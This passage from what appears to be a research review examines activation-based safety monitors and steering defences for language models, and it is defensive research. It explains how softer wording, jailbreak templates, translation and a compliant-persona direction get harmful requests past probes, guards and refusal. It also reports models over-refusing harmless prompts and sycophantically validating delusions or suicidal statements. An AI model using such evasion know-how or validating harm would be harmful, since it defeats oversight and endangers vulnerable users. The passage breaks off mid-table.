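On Llama, the modified method kept most of the protection and made the model refuse fewer OR-Bench and FalseReject prompts than it had before any defence. The OR-Bench result may overstate the improvement, because the training used prompts from the same benchmark. But refusals also fell by almost half on FalseReject, which is a separate dataset. On Mistral, the method removed much, but not all, of the over-refusal that rerouting had caused. Rerouting barely protected Qwen, so there was little over-refusal to remove.

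Mistral lost more protection than the average attack success rates suggest. In tests of the separate changes, plain HarmBench requests succeeded 11.3% of the time with neither change and 22.7% with both. Longer harmful openings raised the success rate further. At the second-longest setting it was 46.7%, apparently because the model continued the harmful answer instead of switching to a refusal.

The weighting may also affect some harms more than others, because it reduces training on harmful requests that resemble harmless ones, and these may be more common in some categories. A request to misuse a medicine can look much like a question about a safe dose, whereas few harmless questions resemble a request for bomb-making instructions. Zhang and colleagues report attack success by type of attack, not by harm category, so we can't tell from their results whether the method weakens protection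 against particular harms.

### False refusals by topic

Most studies of added defences give one over-refusal rate for all subjects. The pruning study by Orgad and colleagues is an exception. It tested harmless finance questions separately and found that pruning made Llama refuse most of them. Other breakdowns by subject come from models without an added defence, so they show where over-refusal already occurs but not how a defence would change it.

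*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often commercial models decline requests in 14 harm categories. Across all models, the rate was about 95% for violent crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm, but 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. These figures don't show how often the models should have answered. Results for a single model are also imprecise, because each model gave around 200 responses, or about 14 per category. For example, versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 50% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, but with 14 responses, the margin of error at that rate is 26 points either way.

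*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that process speech and other audio and found over-refusal in every category, with an average rate of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5. False refusals can also depend on the task as well as the subject. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to adopt different personas and found that they wrongly refused 14.7% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. A defence that increases sensitivity to harmful content could therefore be especially disruptive for content moderators, who need a model to read such content.

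Canesse and colleagues report only averages for steering methods, though their data could be broken down by topic. They divided the original harmful requests into three topics (weapons; cyber misuse; and crime, fraud and abuse), and each request has its own harmless look-alikes. The mix of topics varies by model. Cyber misuse accounts for 58% of the requests used for Llama, so Llama's high rate of false refusals may come mostly from harmless questions about computer security.

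## Tests that change the wording, format or language of a request

Benchmarks contain many harmful requests but relatively few ways of phrasing them. Most HarmBench requests, for example, state their aims plainly. A high score on fraud may therefore mean that a defence covers fraud in general, or only fraud requests phrased the way benchmark authors phrase them. Researchers can find out which by keeping the harm fixed and changing the request's wording, format or language.

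### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one set of harmful requests and the harmless instructions in Alpaca. The researchers then tested it on held-out examples from the same data and on three sets that it had not seen. Each cell gives the range of accuracy across the models:

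| Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The researchers describe the loss as 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on the unfamiliar harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on the unfamiliar harmful ones. Probes on larger models did no better. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 13% of HarmBench requests, compared with 29% for the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version.

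The form of the sentences may explain these failures. The harmful training sets consist largely of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe could do well in training by separating questions from commands, and would then classify a harmful command as harmless. New subject matter can hardly explain the failures, because BeaverTails already covers fourteen kinds of harm. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain them either. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests, so lowering the threshold slightly would mainly have added false alarms.

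Wang and colleagues ran several controlled tests to find out what their probes had learned. They first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so vocabulary alone was enough to do well on the standard test. The probes' high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they had learned anything deeper, though this result doesn't prove that they used vocabulary.

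GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The false alarms therefore came mostly from the sentence structure. Alarming words also caused errors, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

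The researchers conclude that probes learn surface patterns instead of harm. Their evidence supports this for probes trained on such easily separated data, but a model's activations may still contain a usable signal of harm. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested probes on harmful and harmless prompts that shared sentence templates and had similar lengths. A classifier that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, while a probe on the activations reached 0.99. They also held out each of eight XSTest categories in turn and trained probes on the other seven. The AUROC on the held-out category averaged 0.95 but was only 0.78 for discrimination.

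A probe may score each harmful request above its harmless counterpart and still have no threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that scores overlapped across matched pairs. Suppose the harmful request scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.6 in one pair, while in another the harmful request scores 0.5 and the harmless one 0.2. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one at 0.6.

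Typing errors can also disturb a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, although the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. The model usually still interprets the user's intent correctly, so a typo could change how a probe classifies a request without changing how the model interprets it.

### Explicitness and the model's answers

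*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how a request's explicitness, meaning how plainly it states its harmful aim, affects both a model and the monitors that protect it. The study used 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. One version was always the original, and a language model wrote the other two.

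Two language models, one of which had also done the rewriting, checked that the versions asked for the same thing. Two people then reviewed 100 sets. One judged that the aim had stayed the same in 97% of them, the other in all of them. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but ranked all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

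Karne sampled eight responses from Google's Gemma-4-31B to each version of a request and counted that version as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27, 114 and 482.

Softer wording might have turned harmful requests into milder ones, so Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of these requests, or 86%. Human reviewers rated nearly all of a sample of 200 such answers as harmful.

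### Recall on answered requests

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags. Studies usually calculate it over all the harmful requests in a test, including those the model would have refused anyway. Karne also calculated it over only the harmful requests that the model answered, because those are the ones where a monitor can prevent harm.

The study tested a linear probe, an attention probe and a reimplementation of Latent Guard, the detector that uses a model's harm signal. The probes learned from 3,000 WildGuardMix prompts. Latent Guard needs no training beyond averaging the activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It scores a new activation $h$ by comparing it with the two averages:

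$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

This is the same kind of margin that CAM-Steer computes for each harm category. Karne averaged it over several layers, then set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Each cell gives recall on the requests that Gemma refused, then on those that it answered:

| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
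|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67%, 21% | 84%, 35% | 95%, 58% |
| Attention probe | 71%, 22% | 97%, 68% | 99%, 75% |
| Latent Guard | 66%, 24% | 78%, 28% | 88%, 17% |

All three monitors caught refused requests more often than answered ones at every level. Only 12 blunt requests were answered, so the results for them, such as Latent Guard's 17% (two caught), are very imprecise.

The results for direct wording show how overall recall can mislead. If the model refuses $n_r$ requests and answers $n_a$, and the monitor's recall on the two groups is $R_r$ and $R_a$, its overall recall is:

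$$R = \frac{n_r R_r + n_a R_a}{n_r + n_a}$$

Gemma refused 576 direct requests and answered 71. The linear probe caught about 484 of the refused requests (84%) and about 25 of the answered ones (35%). Its overall recall was therefore 79% (509 of 647), even though it missed about 46 of the 71 requests that Gemma answered. If it had caught none of the answered requests, its overall recall would still have been 75%.

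AUROC also hides the problem. On indirect requests it was 0.91 for the linear probe, 0.92 for the attention probe and 0.83 for Latent Guard, which would look respectable in most evaluations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a measure similar to Karne's, which counts detections only among cases where a judge rated the model's output harmful.

Four text guards, which are separate models that check the wording of a request, also missed many of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Their recall on these requests ranged from 4% for Llama Guard 3 to 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The best two guards caught at least twice as many as either probe, so reading activations was no advantage here.

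The choice of probe made little difference. In four other configurations, recall was still 2.7 to 5.7 times as high on indirect requests that the model refused as on those it answered. The worst, a linear probe that averaged over all the tokens of the request, caught only 7% of the answered ones. That design had done best on unfamiliar data in the study of high-stakes conversations, so no single way of combining tokens seems reliably robust.

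A looser threshold catches more of the reworded requests but flags many more harmless prompts. When the attention probe was allowed to flag 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, it missed 93 of the 344 requests that the model had answered only after they were worded more softly, down from 259. The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set it. When Karne used prompts from a different collection of conversations, the attention probe missed 328 of the 344.

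Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. When Karne limited the two probes to flagging 1% of harmless prompts between them, together they missed 276 requests, more than the attention probe missed by itself.

### Results by harm category

Karne also broke down the results for indirect wording by harm category, but only for the four text guards. The last column divides their combined recall on refused requests by their combined recall on answered ones, so a value of 1 would mean no gap:

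| Harm category | Requests | Answered by Gemma | Ratio of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52% | 1.84 |
| Cyber | 37 | 57% | 1.18 |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42% | 1.27 |
| Fraud and non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 1.27 |
| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50% | 1.78 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 1.54 |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 1.88 |
| Other | 21 | 57% | 1.13 |

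The gap appears in every category, so it can't come only from the model answering requests in milder categories. Indirect wording was most effective at getting answers about fraud, while the guards' recall was most uneven for misinformation. Individual guards were sometimes exceptions. For example, WildGuard caught answered cyber requests slightly more often than refused ones, although there were only 37 cyber requests.

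These ratios don't show how many harmful requests got through in each category. A guard that catches 80% of refused requests and 40% of answered ones has the same ratio as a guard that catches 20% and 10%. The categories also omit psychological manipulation. Biological threats are probably underrepresented because the language model that wrote the different versions refused 29 of the original 714 requests, most of them biological, and Karne excluded those.

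The study has no comparable table for the activation monitors. Their overall results still make it risky to treat a high detection rate on plainly worded fraud requests as evidence of how well they detect fraud in general.

### Why softer wording gets past both

The model's own harm signal explains much of the gap. Karne measured how far each request lay along Gemma's harm direction, in units of the standard deviation among harmless prompts. For refused requests, the average reading was 4.9 in blunt wording, 3.9 in direct wording and 3.1 in indirect wording. For answered requests, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 whatever the wording. Latent Guard's threshold corresponds to a reading of 2.1, between the averages for answered and refused requests, so it catches mostly refused requests.

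Rewording the same requests moved them toward the other side of the threshold. For the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the harm reading fell by an average of 3.8 and the refusal reading by 5.7. Latent Guard is useful against jailbreaks that suppress refusal but leave the harm signal largely intact. Softer wording weakens both signals, so Latent Guard becomes less sensitive as the model becomes more willing to answer. Conditional steering that depends on the same harm signal would probably have this weakness too.

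Karne tested for a causal link inside Qwen3Guard, a text guard that is itself a language model. Karne computed the average change in the guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change to its activations on indirect requests, leaving their text unaltered. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding half of the change raised it to 91%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

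A direction computed from differently worded harmless prompts worked nearly as well, raising the share to 96% at full strength. When Karne removed the part of the original change that lay along the guard's harm direction, the share still reached 85%. So the guard seems to treat blunt phrasing itself as a sign of harm. Karne is cautious about this result because it comes from one guard and because information about harm could remain in directions that the experiment didn't remove.

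Some sensitivity to wording may be reasonable, because in ordinary use an indirect question about a dangerous subject is probably more likely than a blunt demand to come from someone with an innocent purpose. The graders knew the original request when they judged the answers, but a monitor receives only the softened version. Still, most of the answers contained the harmful material originally requested, so a monitor that lets them through does not prevent that harm.

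### Training on several wordings

Karne then tried to remove the dependence on wording by retraining Qwen3Guard. The training set contained 450 of the 647 requests, and the other 197 were reserved for testing. Each retrained version had a new threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts:

| Additional training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other harmful test sets |
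|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with alarming but harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on three wordings of only the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard learned to associate indirect wording with harm. Adding three wordings of harmless prompts corrected this. The guard still flagged harmless text with alarming vocabulary, so training for the last version included such text and penalised changes to the guard's earlier scores on harmless examples. This halved the false alarms on XSTest but reduced recall on requests framed as persuasion from 36% to 23%, compared with 8% for the original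 guard.

Developers often try to reduce false alarms by training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but in Karne's tests this made the guard miss more harmful requests. Adding 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the version trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings cut recall on the 24 other test sets from 55% to 44%, which cancelled the improvement. Adding them to the version trained only on the original wording cut its recall on answered indirect requests from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts tend to mention sensitive subjects indirectly, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe. Zhang and colleagues' modified rerouting method could carry a similar risk, because it gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble OR-Bench prompts.

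The remedy also worked on Llama Guard 3, with more false alarms. Karne did not retrain a probe or change Latent Guard, so the remedy's benefit for activation monitors is a prediction. It is plausible because probes also learn whatever style happens to distinguish harmful from harmless examples in their training data. A developer can make that shortcut less useful by including each style of wording in both groups.

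### Changes of format

A jailbreak template surrounds a request with fixed text, and a probe can learn to recognise the template instead of the request. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a probe trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts flagged every harmless prompt placed in a jailbreak template, on both transformer models they tested. Adding harmless prompts in templates to the training data fixed this on both models. It failed in one part of Zamba2, a model that combines two architectures, where the probe still flagged every harmless prompt in a template. On another model, RWKV-6, a role-play template caused the opposite error, lowering the detection rate for harmful prompts from 100% to 0%.

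These probes control a steering defence that works much like CAST, but with a probe in place of the condition vector. Bosco and Srinivasan mainly tested it with AdvBench requests on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running memory instead of attention. Steering lowered the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0% in this main test, and from 93.5% to 5.5% on HarmBench requests.

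If the researchers reused the probe and refusal direction fitted to the earlier data, the result is much better than the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. The varied templates in the training data could account for the difference. HarmBench and AdvBench also both consist mostly of plainly stated commands, so the result is weak evidence about less explicit requests.

Most of the protection comes from the probe. A simpler system that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired protected the model just as well. It wrongly refused 47.5% of difficult OR-Bench prompts, compared with 46.3% for the steered model and 32.5% for the undefended model.

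Retraining defences face a related problem, because training changes the activations on particular harmful text and the change may not carry over to other formats. Simko and colleagues tested this with 159 HarmBench behaviours, which they rewrote with random capital letters and translated into five languages. For each behaviour $i$, they compared how far a defence had moved the activation on an altered version $a$ with how far it had moved the activation on the original. They took the smallest ratio among the altered versions $A_i$ and averaged over the $N$ behaviours:

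$$\mathrm{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A_i} \frac{d(h'_a, h_a)}{d(h'_i, h_i)}$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activation, $h'$ is the defended model's activation and $d$ is a distance. If a defence moves the activation by 10 on the original text, 9 on the capitalised version and 6 on a translation, the smallest ratio is 0.6, for the translation. A value near 1 means the defence moves the activation on even the least affected version about as much as on the original.

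On Llama-3-8B, with a distance based on cosine similarity, rerouting scored 0.49. Triplet training, which also clusters harmful activations, scored 0.66, or 0.70 with the attack module. Changes of format therefore weakened the effect of all three defences, and rerouting lost about half of its effect in the average worst case. The measure can't show whether the remaining effect was enough to prevent a harmful answer, because a defence that moved all activations by the same small amount could score close to 1.

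### Changes of language

A model can recognise that a translated request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. They translated matched harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language. In a middle layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and 0.95 among the Indian-language directions.

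Refusal was less consistent across languages. This was clearest in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. In Sarvam, the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction and occurred mainly in later layers. The model therefore had information about harm in every language but used it less well in some.

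Sarvam's processing also differed more between languages in its later layers. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts most associated with harm in each layer and language. The overlap between the experts identified for English and those for the Indian languages (measured by the Jaccard index) averaged 0.43 in the middle layer and 0.03 in the last. They suggest that this difference could explain why refusal fails in some languages, though a correlation between experts and harm doesn't establish that.

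Steering can make better use of the shared signal. Adding the harm direction at an early-to-middle layer throughout generation made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals on about 13% of the harmful requests, so the effect is clearly larger than chance, even with a margin of error of about 14 points either way on the 65%. Halving the output of the last layer's attention step similarly made the model refuse 54% of previously answered harmful requests and one of 35 harmless ones.

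A probe that uses the shared direction might therefore work better across languages than the model's own refusals do. Its threshold would still need to be chosen carefully, because the average difference between harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If harmless prompts had the same average position in every language, a threshold halfway between the English averages would be 18.7 above that position, which is 75% to 85% of the way to the harmful average in the Indian languages. The probe would then miss many more harmful requests in those languages.

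Monitors that judge each message separately can also miss harm that emerges over several turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026) and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) both identify this weakness, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* only partly resolves it.

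## Studies of conversation and content: psychological harm and misinformation

Most activation defences are trained on requests that are harmful in themselves, such as a request for malware. Psychological harm and misinformation often involve no such request. A chatbot can strengthen a user's delusion over dozens of messages without the user asking for anything forbidden. A journalist and someone trying to keep people from voting could use the same words to ask for a news report about a polling station closing early.

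### Psychological harm without a harmful request

Benchmarks include requests for methods of self-harm. Waibl and colleagues give an example from BELLS-O in which a user who wants to die asks for a dose of a common medicine. The danger is clear from the request itself, so a defence can learn to recognise it. A steering method's self-harm score is therefore weak evidence about whether the method would stop a chatbot from reinforcing a delusion, encouraging dependence or manipulating a user. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) separates such harms from jailbreaks because a safety-trained model can cause them while working as its developers intended.

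Small effects can add up even for a careful user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between an undecided user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and a chatbot that sometimes validates whatever the user currently believes. Some users spiralled into false beliefs. Suppose a user gives a false idea a 50% chance and treats each agreeable reply as weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.2. The user's confidence reaches 86% after ten replies and 97% after twenty, although no single reply raises it by more than five points.

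Harmful replies can look kind. In a conversation that *AI Psychosis* (2026) paraphrases, GPT-5 tells a user that a vision "sounds like memory rather than fantasy". *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses the term "unsafe empathy" for replies that offer emotional validation while also confirming a delusion or enabling harm. It also found that longer runs of accepting a user's premises correlated with slightly more safety interventions later for users who were only distressed (0.26), but with fewer for delusional users (−0.44). A defence that made a model challenge everyone more often might therefore help delusional users but fail those who are only distressed.

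Researchers have begun to build tests for these harms, including *DelusionEval* (2026). The scenarios in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) include a user with psychosis who trusts almost no one except the AI, and another user who keeps seeking reassurance while avoiding anything that might disprove a fear. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that earlier test designs cannot detect deterioration that builds up over time. Developers of activation defences normally use different benchmarks.

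### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents the activation defence that comes closest to addressing these harms. The researchers start from the idea that a chat model can write as many different characters, and that training makes a helpful assistant the default. They wanted to measure how far a model had moved away from that default during a conversation, and they call this movement persona drift.

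They wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had three open models answer 240 questions in each role. Each role had five versions of its instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers that fully adopted the role. Averaging the activations over those answers gave one vector per role, $\mu_r$. The models also answered the same questions as themselves, which gave a default vector $\mu_{\text{default}}$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

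$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \mu_r$$

Here $R$ is the set of fully adopted roles. A separate analysis that looked only for the main way the roles differ found a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end of this direction, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other.

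To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend largely on the user's latest message and little on earlier drift. If so, a defence could correct each reply without keeping a record of the whole conversation.

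The distance of a model's activations from its assistant persona only roughly predicts harmful answers. When the first turn of a conversation put Qwen3-32B in a role and the second asked a harmful question, first replies with activations further from the assistant end tended to be followed by more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often.

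### Activation capping

Capping sets a minimum for the activation's position along the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the minimum, the update is:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min\big(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the minimum $\tau$ is 5, capping leaves the activation $(7, 4)$ unchanged because its component along $v$ is 7. It moves $(3, 4)$, which is 2 below the minimum, to $(5, 4)$. Constant steering would have shifted both activations. Capping checks every token, while CAST checks only the prompt, so capping can act when a model starts to drift late in a conversation.

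Lu and colleagues found that capping one layer was not enough. Their best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of role-playing and default answers. This minimum is near the average position of default answers, so capping may also slightly adjust many ordinary replies.

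The main test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. After a reduction of that size, a jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so performance on new prompts might be somewhat worse. The jailbreaks came from a dataset with 44 harm categories, but the 60% figure combines them all.

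These tests did not measure over-refusal. In related experiments that steered models toward the assistant without a cap, refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually redirected the user to a harmless answer. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Redirection suits a distressed user better than a refusal, which could leave the person without help.

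### Replayed conversations with distressed users

The evidence on psychological harm itself consists of a few conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, a user described a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with them forever. In a third, a user who had grown attached to Llama said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea.

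Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping. Qwen responded to the theory with appropriate caution and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. In the conversation about trauma, it still offered support but suggested that the user contact other people. Llama recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. The researchers don't claim these were the best possible replies.

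Replaying fixed messages allows a clean comparison, but it cannot show how a conversation would have developed, because a real user who received more cautious replies might have calmed down, argued or left for another chatbot. The researchers also used the case studies to check that their settings worked consistently, so the cases serve more as illustrations than as independent tests. No one appears to have measured how often capping prevents delusion or dependence across a large set of conversations, or with real users.

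The effect of capping also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. When the cap was set in English, the model's default replies fell above it only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would change even the model's default state, usually most in languages with little training text.

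Yoo and colleagues did not test capping, so its effect on those replies is unknown. They tested plain steering against a persona jailbreak in nine languages, and at the strongest setting it lowered the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. An axis derived from the user's own language worked at most slightly better than the English one. For a developer, the position of the cap is probably a bigger problem than the direction of the axis.

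### Persona and refusal

A model's persona can also decide whether it acts on a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with the opposite. They added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked 313 harmful questions. They sorted the replies into refusals, incoherent text and the remainder, which they call bypasses:

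| Change to the activations | Refusal | Bypass | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
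| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Strengthening refusal before the persona was introduced had almost no effect, but doing so afterwards restored much of the lost refusal. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona blocks its expression in later layers. They emphasise the recovery to 96.8%, but that result is almost guaranteed, because removing a direction in the layer where it was just added cancels the addition. The recovery at layer 22 is better evidence, since two layers had processed the altered activations by then. The pattern on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was similar but weaker.

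This matters for steering defences that add a refusal direction early in the model, because a compliant persona could override them. It also supports the idea behind capping, that safe behaviour depends on which character the model is writing as. But Zhong and Li found that the compliant persona lies along a largely different direction from the Assistant Axis, which capping uses, with cosines of only 0.10 and 0.13 between them. Both are positive, so a shift of 10 units toward compliance would move the activation about 1 unit toward the assistant end. A cap that triggers only when the activation falls too far from that end would not respond. Zhong and Li did not test capping, and the later layers of larger models might behave differently.

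Protecting distressed users also takes more than refusal. The harmful replies in the replayed conversations were warm and encouraging, and a stronger refusal direction would not necessarily have made the model disagree with a delusion or suggest that the user call a friend.

### Steering warmth and agreement

Other researchers have steered traits more relevant to emotional conversations. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dismissive and then steered it toward compassion. One of their methods reflects an activation across a boundary between dismissive and compassionate text. With the boundary at 5, reflection moves an activation from 3 to 7, whereas a cap at 5 would move it only to 5.

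Across 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated distressed user, steering restored compassion and the effect lasted. Constant steering made the text less coherent as the conversations went on, while reflection kept it coherent and caused less repetition. These results are useful for any defence that has to stay on throughout a long conversation. However, they may not apply to chatbots that agree too readily, which is nearly the opposite problem to being dismissive, and pushing a model toward compassion might even increase unsafe empathy. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that tracks nine aspects of safety, found that steering one behaviour routinely affects others.

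*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trained probes to detect what a model assumes about its user, such as that the person wants emotional support. Steering more strongly along the emotional-support probe's direction consistently made models validate the user more. A developer could try steering the other way to reduce validation, but the reported correlations show only how consistently validation rose with steering strength, not by how much.

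Chia and colleagues used steering to make three models give worse replies to people in crisis. They added a combination of directions for several harmful support patterns to each model. The experiment makes it plausible that a defence could suppress the same directions, but the protection they developed was a written instruction to the model.

### Detecting false claims

Misinformation poses a different problem, because blocking it requires some knowledge of the world. Tests of EVA and CAM-Steer included misinformation, but mostly as requests that a model could recognise as improper. No published test of an activation-level defence appears to give separate results for false news articles, election claims or health claims.

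Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, studied whether a model's activations reveal that a claim is false. They made two copies of each claim, added a multiple-choice question to both, and supplied the answer "true" in one and "false" in the other. They averaged the differences in activation between the copies to get a direction. For each claim alone, they measured how far its activation lay along this direction, and they trained a small classifier to predict from that position whether the claim was false. Because both copies contain the same claim, the direction separates the two answers and may not be the one along which true and false claims differ most.

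Across 11 models with up to 12 billion parameters, accuracy was between 61% and 79% on two datasets of fact-checked claims, LIAR and FACTors. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which dataset had the higher scores. On a third dataset, AVeriTeC, whose labels depend on web evidence, accuracy was 52% to 69%, and asking the largest model whether a claim was true worked slightly better. With 100 test claims per dataset, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

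Such a classifier would be a poor basis for blocking answers. If it were 75% accurate on both true and false claims, it would wrongly flag a quarter of the true ones. It would also miss false claims about events after the model's training, unless the wording gave them away. Even a perfect detector of false claims could not distinguish a fact-checker quoting one from a campaign spreading it. Barcelos and colleagues proposed the method as a supplement to checking evidence and did not use it to block anything.

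Steering toward honesty addresses the narrower problem of a model stating what it has reason to think is false. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods on Llama-3.3-70B using MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. The model's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with one method and to 75.5% with the other. Such steering might make a model less willing to write claims it recognises as false, but it would not help with sincere errors. The researchers did not test false articles or political claims.

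### Text guards as a comparison

Text guards have more detailed results on both kinds of harm. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compared their own guard with nine others on a set of machine-written texts. Some guards have a fixed policy, while others let the operator describe in words what to look for. These are their F1 scores, in percent:

| Guard | Policy | Psychological harm, overall | Psychological manipulation | Election misinformation |
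|---|---|---|---|---|
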